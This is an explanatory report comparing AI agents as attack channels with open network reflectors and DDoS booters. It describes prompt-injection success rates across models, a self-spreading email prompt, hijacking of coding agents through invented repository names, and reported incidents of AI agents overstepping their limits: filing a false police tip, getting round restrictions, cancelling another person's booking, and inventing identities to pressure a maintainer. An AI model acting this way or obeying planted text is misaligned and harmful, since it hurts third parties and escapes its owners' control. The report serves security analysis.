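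Participants made 271,588 attempts and succeeded 8,648 times, or 3.2%. They had the most success with agents that use tools such as email or shopping accounts (4.8%), followed by agents that operate a screen (3.1%) and coding agents (2.5%). No model withstood every attack, but the rates differed widely:

| Model | Successful attempts | Attempts per success |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 8.5% | about 12 |
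| Kimi K2 | 4.8% | about 21 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.3% | about 77 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1.0% | about 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.5% | about 200 |

Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest rate of the 13 and Claude Opus 4.5 the lowest.

In some respects the competition was easier than a real attack. Participants could see the conversation and knew which action they had to cause. The organisers had also asked AI companies to switch off any filters they used to catch injections. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call their rates an upper bound on what an attacker could achieve in a single turn.

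But the rates include every failed attempt, even those by beginners, while a real attacker would publish only the text that worked best. The researchers ran 2,679 successful texts against all the models to see how well they carried over. Claude Opus 4.5 followed 2.5% of them, Gemini 2.5 Pro 45% and Qwen3 VL, a model from Alibaba, 53%. Texts that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 carried over best, succeeding on each of the other models between 44% and 81% of the time. One template, with small changes, succeeded in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

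Newer models may do better. Gemini 3 Pro, which wasn't in the competition, followed only 16% of the same texts.

### From a low rate to many agents

The number of agents that act against a victim depends on how many read the planted text:

agents that act = agents that read the text × share that follow it

If 200,000 agents read the text and 0.5% follow it, 1,000 agents act. At 8.5%, 17,000 do. A rate of 0.5% means a small chance of harm for each agent's owner, but the bakery receives the complaints from all 1,000 agents.

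The rates from the competition are averages over thousands of texts, most of which failed, so they don't predict how many agents would follow any one text. When the researchers retried texts that had worked on a Claude or GPT model, at least half worked again on the same model. A text that works once will therefore probably work on many copies of that model, and most copies will probably resist one that fails.

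An attacker can exploit this by testing texts on their own account. If about one attempt in 200 succeeds, finding a text that works against even the most resistant model in the competition would take about 200 attempts on average. If half of the agents running that model then followed the text, 2,000 agents reading it would produce 1,000 complaints.

Half is probably too high for a real attack. The researchers repeated the same conversation, whereas real agents would arrive at the page with different tasks and tools. The harmful actions in the competition were also closely related to what the agent was already doing. Filing a complaint has little to do with comparing cakes, and the competition didn't test how often agents follow instructions so unrelated to their task.

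The attacker must also get many agents to read the text. This is difficult, according to *Beware of Agentic Botnets* (Spira, Cohen and colleagues, 2026), because anyone can put text on an obscure page but few agents will visit it, and changing a popular page usually requires breaking into a well-protected server. Researchers have found two ways around this, one using email and the other using names that models invent.

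### A prompt that spreads by email

In 2024 Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi demonstrated a prompt that could spread from one AI email assistant to the next. They called it Morris II, after a program that spread across the internet in 1988. An assistant that read the prompt in an incoming email would copy it into the emails it sent, where the recipients' assistants would read it. The prompt could also make each assistant send spam or leak private data.

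Whether such a prompt keeps spreading depends on a simple product:

new assistants affected by each one = emails it sends × share of recipients whose assistants follow the prompt

If an assistant sends the prompt to 30 people and 5% of their assistants follow it, each affected assistant leads to 1.5 more. Starting from a single email, the tenth round alone adds about 58 affected assistants. If only 3% follow the prompt, each affected assistant leads to an average of 0.9 more, and the spread dies out. A modest improvement in the models' resistance can therefore stop the prompt from spreading, whereas the same improvement would only reduce the number of agents that obey a planted review.

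The prompt can spread only among people whose assistants both read and send email, and recipients without one don't count towards the 5%.

### Names that models invent

Spira and colleagues found a way to make agents fetch the attacker's text themselves. Programmers share software in online folders called repositories, most of them on the website GitHub. A repository's address includes the names of its owner and the project, but people often remember only the project. When a programmer tells a coding agent to download a project by name, the agent has to fill in the owner. If it doesn't look up the owner, it may invent one. An attacker who has already registered the invented name controls what the agent downloads.

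The researchers asked six models for the download command for 15 repositories, 100 times each. The models named the wrong owner in 0.9% of answers for five well-known projects from 2013 to 2018 and in 92.4% for ten popular projects from 2025, probably because the 2025 projects were too new to appear in the training data. The paper's abstract gives a lower figure, "up to 85%".

A wrong answer is useful to an attacker only if the invented owner's name is still unregistered, as it was in 27% of all answers about the recent projects. Different models also tended to invent the same names, so an attacker who registered one name could receive requests from several products.

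The same problem affects skills, add-ons that give a personal assistant new abilities. The researchers studied OpenClaw, an assistant that people run on their own computers, and ClawHub, a marketplace with more than 56,000 skills for it. They asked OpenClaw to install 14 skills, ten times each. In 127 of 140 attempts (91%), it tried to install a skill under a name that nobody had registered. For ten of the skills, this happened every time.

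One of the 14 was the second-most-downloaded skill on ClawHub, with 212,000 installs. In a separate test with four models, 38 of 40 requests for it led to the same unregistered name, and none led to the real skill. Most of the installs therefore probably came from another route, such as typed commands. An attacker would need to know how many people ask an assistant for the skill by name, and the install count doesn't show that.

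### From a wrong name to a hijacked computer

To test the whole attack, the researchers registered false names and published harmless copies of the real software under them. They added hostile instructions only on their own test machines. An attack counted as successful if the agent fetched the false copy and then obeyed the instructions, either by running the attacker's program or by misusing its own tools, for instance to send out a summary of the conversation.

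| Type of agent | Products | Trials per test | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding tools | Cursor, Cursor CLI, Gemini CLI, Windsurf, Copilot Chat, Cline | 20 | 20–65% |
| Personal assistants | OpenClaw, ZeroClaw, NanoClaw | 10 | 40–100% |

Across the six coding tools, the attacker's program ran in 44 of 120 trials, or 37%. OpenClaw's lowest rate was 40%, with an OpenAI model that inspected the skill's files first and sometimes refused to run them. With so few trials, the rate for any one product is uncertain.

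A program on someone's computer can do more than a single hijacked action. It can give the attacker lasting control of the machine, and many such machines under one person's command form a botnet. Attackers have long used botnets to flood websites. Suppose 10,000 people ask their coding tools for a project, and the attack succeeds for 37% of them. If each hijacked computer then requests a page from the bakery every two and a half seconds, as the WordPress blogs did in 2016, the bakery receives

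10,000 × 0.37 × 0.4 = 1,480 requests per second

These requests would come from ordinary homes and offices rather than an AI company's servers, so the company couldn't stop them by limiting its own fetchers. The AI agent's part in the attack would end once it ran the program.

This is only a calculation, because Spira and colleagues showed that an attacker's program could run on test machines but didn't assemble a botnet or attack a victim. The 37% comes from a project that suited the attack unusually well. The models gave the same false name for it in more than half of their answers on average, whereas no single name appeared in more than about 35% of answers for any of the ten other recent projects. Three of the coding tools obeyed the instructions only after the user asked a further question, such as how to run the software. GitHub might find and remove a hostile repository before 10,000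 people had asked for it, which the researchers couldn't test because they never published one.

The simplest remedy is to make the agent search the web for the correct repository name first. In 1,381 test runs with one coding tool, the agent named the correct repository 93% of the time when it had searched and 1% when it hadn't. Some models already searched in most runs, and their error rates for recent projects fell to between 0% and 8%.

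### How the companies replied

When Spira and colleagues reported the problem, several companies said it was outside the scope of their security programmes. GitHub replied that anyone may register an unclaimed name and that the risk came from AI tools that trust what they download. Cursor's programme excluded prompt injection. OpenAI and Anthropic excluded problems with model output, and Anthropic added that other companies made the tools. Google filed a bug for its product team to assess, and Cline said it would consider warnings. ClawHub agreed that invented names were a risk and was considering reserving the most dangerous ones.

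NanoClaw runs its agent in a container, a sealed-off part of the computer, and its developers replied that the researchers' attack program had stayed inside it, as intended. That protects the owner's other files but may not protect outsiders. The program had still been able to send data over the internet, so the agent could presumably send requests to the bakery too.

### False reports, unwanted bookings and harassment

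A single false report can do harm, whereas a flood of requests needs many machines. Agents have already filed false reports without any attacker involved. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on 9 October 2026, lists cases in which Claude took unintended actions on real websites. It submitted a sensitive form, exploited a simple software flaw to run commands on a server, and got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token. It also used link-shortening services to get around limits in its fetch tool, which shows that a rule about addresses can fail even when nobody is trying to break it.

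Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports that on 18 July Claude Haiku 4.5 was taking a test that required it to invent and perform tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a Philadelphia police form for tips. Claude submitted a tip saying it might have seen someone matching the description near the scene, although the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) adds that Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but hadn't forbidden it to submit forms in general.

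The tip was marked as spam, and no investigator followed it up. Anthropic says the cases it has found had "minimal real-world impact". The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". Anthropic has switched off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it is sure its monitoring catches such behaviour.

In addition to the police tip, Anthropic's agents sent 20 incomplete visa applications to the US State Department in May and August, after the practice websites they were supposed to use failed to load, according to Cross (2026) in *Anthropic AI Agent Filed Real Visa Forms on US Gov Site*.

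An agent can also harm an outsider while helping its owner. TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 4.6 Found a Gym API Flaw* describes a test in which the security company Aikido recreated an incident involving Andrew Bird, an Australian software developer. Aikido had an agent book a place at a simulated gym. In nine of ten runs, the agent got around the rule about how early members could book. In two, it also cancelled another member's reservation, which the gym's software should not have allowed. The members were fictional, but a real member would have lost their place.

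The most serious case occurred while the UK's AI Security Institute was testing how well AI agents could break into computer systems. One agent tried to add malicious code to an open-source project. Without being told to deceive anyone, it invented several online identities and used them to press the project's maintainer, a real person, to approve the code. The institute disclosed the case in August 2026, and *AI Agents Are Really Starting To Get This Hacking Thing* (Alspach, 2026) quotes its account.

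Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test in nine of 43 runs, affecting real people and organisations. AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access, and the safeguards that normally limit Anthropic's models in this kind of work were off. Stokel-Walker's *Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests* reports that agents running on OpenAI's models also took unauthorised actions.

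These cases show that agents can carry out such actions and that the models' own restraint sometimes fails, but they don't show how easily a stranger could cause the same actions with planted text. In the police case, Claude had a vague task and access to a form, and it was neither under attack nor trying to break into anything.

An attacker who could repeat such actions through many agents would mainly use up people's time. If an employee needs five minutes to check a report, 1,000 false reports take

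1,000 × 5 ÷ 60 ≈ 83 hours

or about two working weeks. Spam filters may catch some of the reports, as happened in Philadelphia, but agents can word each one differently and send it from a different person's account. A public office also can't simply discard reports that look doubtful, because some of them may be true. The same applies to fake bookings at a restaurant or angry messages to one person, where even a few dozen could be enough.

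### What has been seen outside tests

Attackers have already put hostile material where agents will find it. Spira and colleagues cite a study that found 824 malicious skills on ClawHub. ClawHub says it scans what people publish and blocks harmful releases, but the researchers point to other work showing that simple techniques can get past such scans. That count doesn't show how many people installed the malicious skills or whether any were meant for attacks on third parties.

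The fake sign-ups that DataDome attributed to Perplexity's browser did affect a third party, but DataDome had no evidence that planted text caused them. Neither case shows a stranger turning many people's agents on one victim.

The victim might not recognise such an attack. The bakery would receive complaints from people with different names, addresses and connections, and nothing in the complaints would point to the review page that all their agents had read. Someone with access to the agents' records could find the common source by looking for the same planted text in each.

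Anthropic has searched records on that scale for a different purpose. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes four cases in which Claude broke into outsiders' systems during security tests, because a configuration error had connected it to the real internet. A first search of about 141,000 records found only three of the cases. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million the scan flagged. This second search found no other cases as serious as the four.

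Those records came from Anthropic's own tests, training and research. A search for planted instructions would have to cover customers' conversations, which are private. The agents in one attack might also run on models from several companies. For an assistant like OpenClaw, the full record of what the agent read and did may exist only on its owner's machine.

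## Who pays for an open reflector, and why does it stay open?

The owner of an open time server can stop attackers from using it by switching off a debugging feature or refusing requests from outside. The work might take an hour, but the owner gains almost nothing from it because the floods go to other people. If an attacker spreads a flood of 10 gigabits per second over 5,000 servers, each sends 2 megabits per second, which its owner may never notice. A bakery targeted by the flood may lose a day's orders, but it can't find 5,000 server owners and pay each for an hour's work.

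Economists call this an *externality*, a cost or benefit that falls on a third party and isn't reflected in the price. An owner who weighs only their own costs and benefits will leave the server open, even if closing it would save other people far more than it would cost the owner.

Internet providers that let forged packets out of their networks are in the same position. According to *SAVing the Internet* (Lone, Korczyński and colleagues, 2020), a provider that wants to check sender addresses must either keep a list of its own addresses up to date by hand or have its routers check every packet, which takes suitable hardware. The benefit goes to the victims of attacks elsewhere. Customers can't see whether a provider checks, so checking doesn't affect its reputation. Attackers need only a handful of networks that don't check, so a provider that does may see no fall in attacks.

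### Which providers check sender addresses

Lone and colleagues studied 334 large broadband providers in about 60 countries between April and September 2019 to find out why some check for forged addresses anyway. Some of their data came from volunteers running Spoofer, a program that tries to send forged packets from the volunteer's connection. The rest came from transparent forwarders, which are routers that pass on a query under the original sender's address. When such a query got out of the provider's network, the researchers knew the provider had not checked it.

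They found 250 providers whose networks had at least one part that didn't block forged packets. Of these, 149 blocked them in other parts of their networks.

The researchers then compared the 250 providers to find which traits were associated with a large unchecked share of addresses. Their statistical model accounts for a little under half of the variation. Larger providers mostly had a larger unchecked share, probably because they have to set up the check in more places. (One passage in the paper's discussion says the opposite, but the model doesn't support it.) Providers that used RPKI, a system for proving who owns a block of addresses, had an unchecked share about 30% smaller. The share was larger for providers with more open amplifiers on their networks, and smaller for those in countries with more developed communications networks.

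Subscription prices and revenue made no significant difference, although the researchers lacked those figures for 68 of the providers. This is some evidence that providers don't skip the check for lack of money. Those that check seem also to do other work that mostly benefits outsiders, such as signing their addresses and closing amplifiers. These are only correlations, so they don't show whether persuading a provider to do one of these things would lead it to do the others.

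Lone and colleagues point out that a provider has a selfish reason to deal with hijacked computers that send spam from its network. Other companies may put the provider on a blocklist, and then its own customers' email stops arriving. A provider that lets out forged packets rarely faces such a penalty, because the packets don't show which network they came from.

### Thirteen years at about a quarter

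The share of networks that allow forgery has hardly changed since 2013. The Internet Society (2013) published an estimate of about 25% from the researchers who ran the Spoofer project. CAIDA, the San Diego research centre that now runs the project, reports in *State of IP Spoofing* that 202 of 777 networks tested in the year to November 2026, or 26%, let out at least some forged IPv4 packets. These figures leave out tests made from behind a router that rewrites addresses, because such a router can block the forged packets itself.

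Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) got a much worse result in *Source Address Validation Deployment Status*. Of the 2,648 IPv4 networks they tested, only 11% consistently blocked outgoing forgeries. The two results differ largely because this team tested through misconfigured devices as well as volunteers, and such devices mostly reveal networks that let forged packets out. When no answer comes back, the researchers can't tell whether the network blocked the packet or had no such device. For IPv6, where they had only volunteers' tests, 80.5% of networks consistently blocked forgeries.

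Volunteers skew the result in the other direction, because people who know nothing about the problem seldom install a program to test for it. The true share of IPv4 networks that allow forgery is therefore probably between 26% and 89%. That range is too wide to be of much use, but even the lower figure would be bad, since 26% of the internet's more than 60,000 networks is over 15,000.

An article on CircleID (2014), a website about internet infrastructure, argued that the problem was not a tragedy of the commons because operators had their own reasons to filter. Filtering was getting easier, and operators pay for the bandwidth that malicious traffic uses. The objection has some support, since about three quarters of the networks in CAIDA's tests do block forgeries, and a purely selfish operator in a tragedy of the commons would have no reason to. But the bandwidth argument is weak, because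 most operators in a survey cited by Lone and colleagues said forged packets made up only a small part of their traffic. The share of open networks has also stayed the same, and in a randomised trial reported in Lone's dissertation, also called *SAVing the Internet* (2022), notifying operators didn't significantly help.

Some operators may be unsure what they would gain from checking addresses. *EZ-SAVE*, a study that simulates several ways of doing so, cites a survey in which equipment makers and operators wanted more data on how well these methods work and more guidance on using them.

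### What attackers pay

Attackers can sell floods cheaply because strangers' servers send most of the traffic. In *Stress Testing the Booters*, Karami, Park and McCoy (2015) examined leaked databases from two booters and eight weeks of data that a third displayed on its website. They also bought the cheapest monthly subscription from each of 15 booters, for $2.50 to $18.99, and used them to attack their own server.

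| Booter | Period | Paying customers | Revenue | Attacks | Revenue per attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asylum Stresser | October 2011–March 2013 | 3,963 | $35,382 | 483,373 | 7 cents |
| Lizard Stresser | December 2014–January 2015 | 176 | $3,368 | 15,998 | 21 cents |
| VDO | December 2014–February 2015 | 2,779 | about $52,800 | 138,010 | 38 cents |

Revenue per attack, calculated here from the other columns, is tiny because subscribers could launch unlimited attacks, usually one to four at a time. Most victims were home connections and game servers.

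A booter's main expense was renting the servers that sent the forged requests. A dedicated server with a one-gigabit connection cost about $300 to $500 a month. Karami and colleagues rented two smaller servers, for $35 and $60 a month, from companies that advertised on underground forums. Both could send forged packets, and both reached the internet through the same American provider. An attacker can therefore buy access to a network that allows forgery instead of searching thousands of networks for one.

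All 15 booters offered amplification as their default attack, and it made up 72% of the attacks on VDO. The researchers measured an average bandwidth amplification factor of 30 for DNS. A typical booter attack reached two to three gigabits per second. One rented server couldn't have supplied even one such attack without reflectors, but in theory it could feed ten at once through DNS reflectors.

Prices have stayed low. *Assessing the Aftermath* (Vu, Kristoff and colleagues, 2025) puts booter subscriptions at a few dollars a month, or about $20 for unlimited use. Most booters earn very little, though a few large ones have taken in hundreds of thousands of dollars. In September 2026 the US Justice Department seized NightmareStresser, which had more than 550,000 users and charged between €25 and €19,999 (Greig, 2026, *DOJ takes down NightmareStresser DDoS platform*). Other sellers remain. The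 security company Kaspersky studied 256,000 darknet posts and identified 148 sellers, whose subscriptions started at $1 (Gadgets Magazine, 2026, *DARKNET DDOS ATTACKS CAN COST AS LITTLE AS USD30, KASPERSKY FINDS*). An attack arranged through a broker cost between $30 and $2,000, depending on the target, the length of the attack and the features included (Gibson, 2026, *The ever-lower cost of launching a DDoS attack*).

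The attacks on sale seem to be changing, however. In the Kaspersky study, 92% of offers included application-layer attacks, which send a website requests that look like those of ordinary visitors. That figure doesn't show what customers use, because Kaspersky counted what sellers advertise and one offer may list several methods. One reason for the change may be that companies such as Cloudflare now filter out reflected UDP traffic for many websites, which Vu and colleagues say has made that traffic less effective. An AI company's fetcher also sends page requests, and booters have used other people's web software to send floods before. Karami and colleagues saw some booters offering floods sent through websites built with WordPress and a similar program, Joomla.

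### Why closing 99% may not be enough

Suppose an attack needs 5,000 reflectors and a million exist. If the owners of 99% of them close their servers, the attacker still has twice as many as the attack needs:

1,000,000 × 0.01 = 10,000

To leave the attacker short, the owners would have to close more than

1 − 5,000 ÷ 1,000,000 = 99.5%

The first 995,000 closures leave the bakery as exposed to that attack as before. The 300,000th closure is necessary, but neither the owner who makes it nor anyone who measures attacks can see a difference. If the attack needs only 1,000 reflectors, the top of the range that Koch and colleagues gave for most attacks, the share of reflectors that can close without reducing the bakery's exposure rises to 99.9%.

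A figure of 5,000 is realistic for the booters that Karami and colleagues tested. The booters' lists of time servers ranged from 27 to 8,551 machines, and their lists of DNS servers from 1,827 to 93,362. The nine booters that offered DNS attacks together used about 181,000 DNS servers, roughly 2% of the 7.8 million that Rossow estimated.

In practice there is no sharp threshold, partly because attackers prefer some reflectors to others. Karami and colleagues found that nearly 80% of the DNS servers used by booters were still open at the same address a month later, whereas in earlier scans of all open DNS servers, 50–60% were gone within a week. Closing one of the stable servers that booters use hurts attackers more than closing a router that would have disappeared within days anyway.

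The other reason is that attackers share reflectors. If 10,000 are left and ten attacks of 5,000 reflectors each run at the same time, the average reflector has to take part in

10 × 5,000 ÷ 10,000 = 5 attacks

The reflector's connection may not be fast enough for all five, and its owner is more likely to notice. Closing 99% of open reflectors would therefore reduce the total traffic attackers can send, even though any one attacker could still attack the bakery.

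The same problem is worse for checking sender addresses, because an attacker needs only one network that lets out forged packets to reach reflectors all over the world.

### How AI companies' incentives differ

The owner of an open time server pays almost nothing when an attacker uses it. An AI company pays for each page it fetches and, usually, for a model to read it. If the attacker has a free account or a flat-rate subscription, the company bears that cost, so it has a reason to set a limit. If the attacker is a developer who pays by the token, the company earns money from the attack until somebody complains. The prices are public, but their effect on companies' behaviour is inferred, and there is evidence that it can be weak. Google's servers downloaded Ipeirotis's pictures repeatedly, and nobody at Google stopped them. The fetches caused by the ChatGPT crawler flaw probably cost OpenAI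 little, because nobody had asked a model anything.

AI companies also have reputations to protect, and the bakery can usually tell from its log which one fetched its pages. OpenAI fixed its flaw soon after journalists wrote about it, when Flesch's own reports had not led to a fix. This one case doesn't show how much publicity matters in general. A company can avoid this pressure by not identifying its fetcher, as xAI did in the tests by Chen and colleagues.

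The small number of large AI companies helps too. When OpenAI switched off one interface, it closed that opening for every attacker at once, which no owner of a time server could do. But each company may have far more capacity than a time server. If five companies' fetchers could each send enough requests to take the bakery offline, and only four of the companies introduced a limit, the attacker would use the fifth. Internet providers have the same weakest-link problem, but with five companies it is easier to see who hasn't acted.

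Companies also have other incentives not to limit their agents and crawlers. An assistant that answers quickly and can read any page is presumably easier to sell than one that delays its requests, though none of the studies of AI fetchers measured how much customers care. There is better evidence that some buyers of web data will pay to get around websites' defences. Krebs on Security (2025) reports on Aisuru, a botnet of at least 700,000 hijacked routers, cameras and similar devices. Its operators had used it for record-breaking flood attacks, but then began renting out the devices as proxies, which make a customer's traffic seem to come from an ordinary household. Experts told the site that proxies like these were feeding large-scale data collection for AI projects. Businesses that pay to evade websites' limits are unlikely to restrict their own crawlers, though the report doesn't show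 that any major AI company was a customer.

Limits can also annoy users, which is the reason Facebook gave in 2014 for declining to fix the flaw in Notes. A cap on requests to each website would affect users most when many of them ask about the same site at once, for instance during an election or a storm. Stored copies would serve only some of those requests.

Website owners could in principle punish a careless AI company by blocking its fetcher, much as mail companies block providers that send spam. The threat is weaker here because a mail company loses little by refusing spam, while a bakery that blocks the fetcher may lose customers.

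People who run agents on their own computers have the least incentive to secure them. The owner of a hijacked OpenClaw assistant is much like the owner of an open router. The computer sends a few extra requests, the owner doesn't notice, and the harm goes to someone else. A single owner won't attract press coverage and has no security team to receive reports. This is an argument by analogy, since nobody seems to have measured how many such agents exist or how quickly their owners install fixes. If there are ever millions of these agents, the arithmetic for reflectors will apply to them too.

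### Would an attacker switch to AI services?

An attacker can already rent a botnet to flood a website, so an AI service is only worth using if it is cheaper or can do something a botnet can't. A flood of 1,000 requests per second for one hour, for example, is 3.6 million requests.

At the price Chen and colleagues paid Anthropic, about $2 per million tokens, a question that uses 2,000 tokens, enough for a short page, costs 0.4 cents. For 3.6 million questions, each causing one request, the attacker would pay

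3,600,000 × $0.004 = $14,400

A service that sends six requests per question, as xAI's does, would reduce this to $2,400 if it charged the same. These assumptions favour the AI service, because a typical-sized homepage would use about 60,000 tokens, 30 times as many as assumed here, unless the attacker told the service to read only the beginning.

Security Affairs reported an older Kaspersky estimate that criminals charged about $25 an hour for a botnet attack and spent $7 to run one from 1,000 computers. If each computer sends one request per second, the flood is the same size, at 1,000 requests per second.

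| Source of 1,000 requests per second | Price for one hour |
|---|---|
| Paid AI service, one request per question | $14,400 |
| Paid AI service, six requests per question | $2,400 |
| Free AI accounts with 20 questions a day each | no charge, but 180,000 accounts |
| Rented botnet of 1,000 computers | about $25 |
| A flaw like the one in ChatGPT's crawler | no charge |

The botnet is about 100 to 600 times cheaper than the paid services. The $25 figure is old, but more recent prices are similar. Kaspersky's figures from around 2024 put botnets at $30 to $4,800 a month to hire and $99 to $10,000 to buy. There is no shortage of hijacked devices either. The Kimwolf botnet had taken over millions of them, according to Krebs on Security's *Category Archives*. Canadian police arrested its alleged operator in May 2026. Demand for proxies could make attacks more expensive if botnet owners earn more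 by renting out their devices for data collection, but the prices Kaspersky reported in October 2026 show no sign of that.

Price matters less to an attacker who has stolen an AI account, because the bill goes to the account's owner. Thieves already look for the keys to such accounts. But using a stolen account for a flood would probably get it blocked within hours, and the thief might do better by selling it.

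Disguises are harder to compare, because a botnet can provide some but not others. It can imitate ordinary visitors by using household connections, which are cheap to rent. TechNadu's *Aisuru and Kimwolf Botnets Operational Mechanics* describes a service that advertised more than six million of these connections, many from Kimwolf, at 30 cents per gigabyte. But a household connection won't get past a firewall that exempts only known AI companies. An attacker who needs that exemption may need it for only one request, which would cost less than a cent. Hijacked agents might also send the bakery complaints from a thousand real people's email accounts, which a botnet made of cameras can't do.

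On these figures, attackers have little reason to send floods through AI services that charge per question, but good reason to use them for a few requests that need a trusted sender. The few known cases fit this, since DataDome described individual probes and slow sign-ups, not floods.

A new flaw that let anyone trigger thousands of fetches for free would quickly make agents and crawlers more attractive to attackers. Booters would have a use for it, as they did for WordPress, and could add it to the attack methods they already sell.

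## What has worked to close network reflectors?

Booters depend on reflectors that other people leave open, and owners have closed almost all of one kind. Of the time servers that attackers could use for the largest floods, about 95% stopped answering the exploited request between December 2013 and June 2014. Campaigns against other reflectors have taken much longer, and police action against booters has had only brief effects.

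### The time-server campaign

In *Exit from Hell?*, Kührer, Hupperich and colleagues (2014) describe the campaign they ran with other security organisations. Every week from November 2013, they scanned all IPv4 addresses for time servers that answered either of two requests. At the peak, 1.65 million servers answered monlist, the debugging request that returns a list of recent visitors. The other request, for details of the server's software, multiplies traffic about 24 times, and about 7.4 million servers answered it, including those that answered monlist. One change to a server's settings disabled both requests without stopping it from setting other machines' clocks. Newer versions of the software already protected monlist, but most administrators didn't know about the problem.

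About 41% of the servers ran Cisco's software, so the researchers contacted Cisco, which published instructions for its customers. MITRE and CERT/CC, an American centre that coordinates responses to software flaws, published advisories too. The researchers also sent lists of the monlist servers' addresses to contacts at hundreds of large internet providers and to national response teams. Clearing houses such as Shadowserver forwarded the lists to their subscribers.

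| Date | Servers answering monlist | Servers answering the software request |
|---|---|---|
| 15 December 2013 | 1,651,199 | 7,364,792 |
| 24 February 2014 | 126,080 | 4,802,212 |
| 20 June 2014 | 87,463 | not reported |

The number of monlist servers fell by 92.4% in ten weeks. It hardly changed in late December, when the security company Symantec wrote about the attacks. It dropped by 15.4% after MITRE's advisory and a first, incomplete list of addresses, and by another 43.4% in the week when the researchers twice sent out a complete list and two more advisories appeared. A scanner on another network found some servers that the main scanner had missed, but far too few to explain the fall.

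The researchers sent out addresses only for the monlist servers. Owners of the others had to rely on the public advisories. Subtracting one column from the other shows how those servers fared:

December: 7,364,792 − 1,651,199 = 5,713,593

February: 4,802,212 − 126,080 = 4,676,132

That is a fall of 18%, against 92% for the servers on the lists. This suggests that sending lists works better than publishing advice, but it wasn't a controlled experiment. Attackers were using monlist at the time, which gave owners a stronger reason to disable it. A server that blocked only monlist would also have moved into the other group.

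Internet providers, rather than individual owners, probably made many of the closures. In 73 networks, more than 100 vulnerable servers disappeared from one week to the next and none came back, which suggests that the provider had blocked the request for everyone. About two thirds of the monlist servers were in the United States, where only 2.6% remained open by late February, compared with 35% in France and 48% in Taiwan. Kührer and colleagues suggest that the difference may be because they had more contacts in the United States than in Taiwan.

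### A second count, and the effect on attacks

*Taming the 800 Pound Gorilla*, by Czyz, Kallitsis and colleagues, uses weekly scans from a separate group, the OpenNTPProject. The scans found 1.4 million monlist servers on 10 January 2014 and about 106,000 on 18 April, again a fall of 92%. More than half of the servers were gone after two weeks, but the number hardly changed from mid-March. About 45% of the networks with a monlist server in January still had at least one in April.

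With fewer time servers to exploit, attackers used them in 41% of floods larger than 20 gigabits per second in April, down from 70% in March. But each remaining server sent about ten times as many packets as before. The number of victims seen each week more than tripled between January and mid-March, although the average victim received only about a tenth as many packets. This fits the threshold calculation for reflectors, in which closing most of them limits total traffic long before it protects any particular victim.

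Providers also had a selfish reason to act, because networks that contained vulnerable time servers had to carry the traffic they produced. At its peak in February, time-server traffic made up about 1% of all internet traffic, a thousand times its share in November. Engineers who spoke to Czyz and colleagues thought that this burden had helped to motivate the clean-up. Colorado State University secured its nine vulnerable servers on 24 January, and its time-server traffic returned to normal.

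### Why open DNS servers took longer

The people behind the OpenNTPProject had been publishing similar counts of open DNS servers for about a year, with a peak of 33.9 million, but publicity hardly reduced the number. In weekly scans by Kührer and colleagues, the number of open DNS servers stayed between 23 and 25.5 million while the monlist servers were disappearing.

The number did fall later. *Don't Forget to Lock the Front Door!* (2020) reports that a scan in December 2019 found 4.0 million, and Koch and colleagues put the figure at about 1.7 million in 2025. Taken at face value, that is a fall of 95% from the peak, about the same as for monlist, but it took more than a decade. Some of the fall may come from differences in counting, since Rossow estimated only 7.8 million for roughly the same period as the peak. The public counts also have a gap because the project that had found the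 33.9 million stopped scanning in January 2017, according to *Domain Name System Security and Privacy* (2020).

Czyz and colleagues suggest that open DNS servers were harder to close because many are home routers, which are much more difficult to update or replace than professionally run machines. A household may not know that its router responds to DNS queries from anyone on the internet, and may keep the router until it breaks. Much of the later decline could have come from people replacing old routers, though the counts don't show the cause.

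It was also harder to tell anyone which DNS servers to fix. One week after the first scan, 94% of the vulnerable time servers were still at the same address, but only 47% of the open DNS servers were. Most of the missing devices seem to have been on home connections whose addresses change often. About half the addresses on a list of DNS servers were therefore out of date within a week, and were useful only to a provider that could look up which customer had used each one on the day of the scan.

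A DNS server can't turn off the function attackers exploit, as a time server can with monlist, because it has to answer queries, and some of the answers are long. Its owner can refuse queries from outside or shorten the answers. In 2020, the DNS Flag Day campaign recommended a default limit of 1,232 bytes for answers over UDP, mainly so that networks wouldn't have to split them. The usual limit had been 4,096 bytes, so the new one also cuts the largest possible answer by 70%. *Amplification Detection* (Politowicz, 2024) cites research that found the new limit spreading but the old one still the most common.

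Politowicz's tests of servers in Sweden suggest that the monlist fix has lasted there. Almost none of the nearly 49,000 time servers still answered monlist requests, though some answered other debugging requests, with amplification factors between 6 and 92. None of the 675 memcached servers could be used for amplification, but some DNS servers had amplification factors above 100.

### Experiments with warnings

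Unlike the time-server campaign, the experiment in *You've Got Vulnerability* (Li, Durumeric and colleagues, 2016) had a control group. The researchers collected contacts for thousands of networks with security problems and divided them at random. They emailed some contacts directly, reported other networks' problems to national response teams or to US-CERT, the American team, and sent the control group nothing.

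After two weeks, network operators who had received a detailed email were 2.4 times as likely as the control group to have fixed at least one machine with a firewall gap, and three times as likely to have fixed exposed industrial equipment. The emails did little to get amplifiers fixed. Reports sent to US-CERT worked no better than sending nothing, perhaps because the agency never forwarded them. A second email to people who had ignored the first didn't help with any of the problems. Even in the most successful groups, most recipients did nothing, and those who acted often fixed only some of their machines.

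The five recipients of the amplifier emails who asked for more information all wanted logs that showed an attack. Owners may have become used to warnings that their servers could be misused and now act only on proof of misuse. The contrast with the time-server campaign could also come from timing, because the owners who were easiest to persuade had already acted by the time the amplifier emails were sent. In the trial in Lone's dissertation, telling 2,320 network operators that their networks let out forged packets had no significant effect either.

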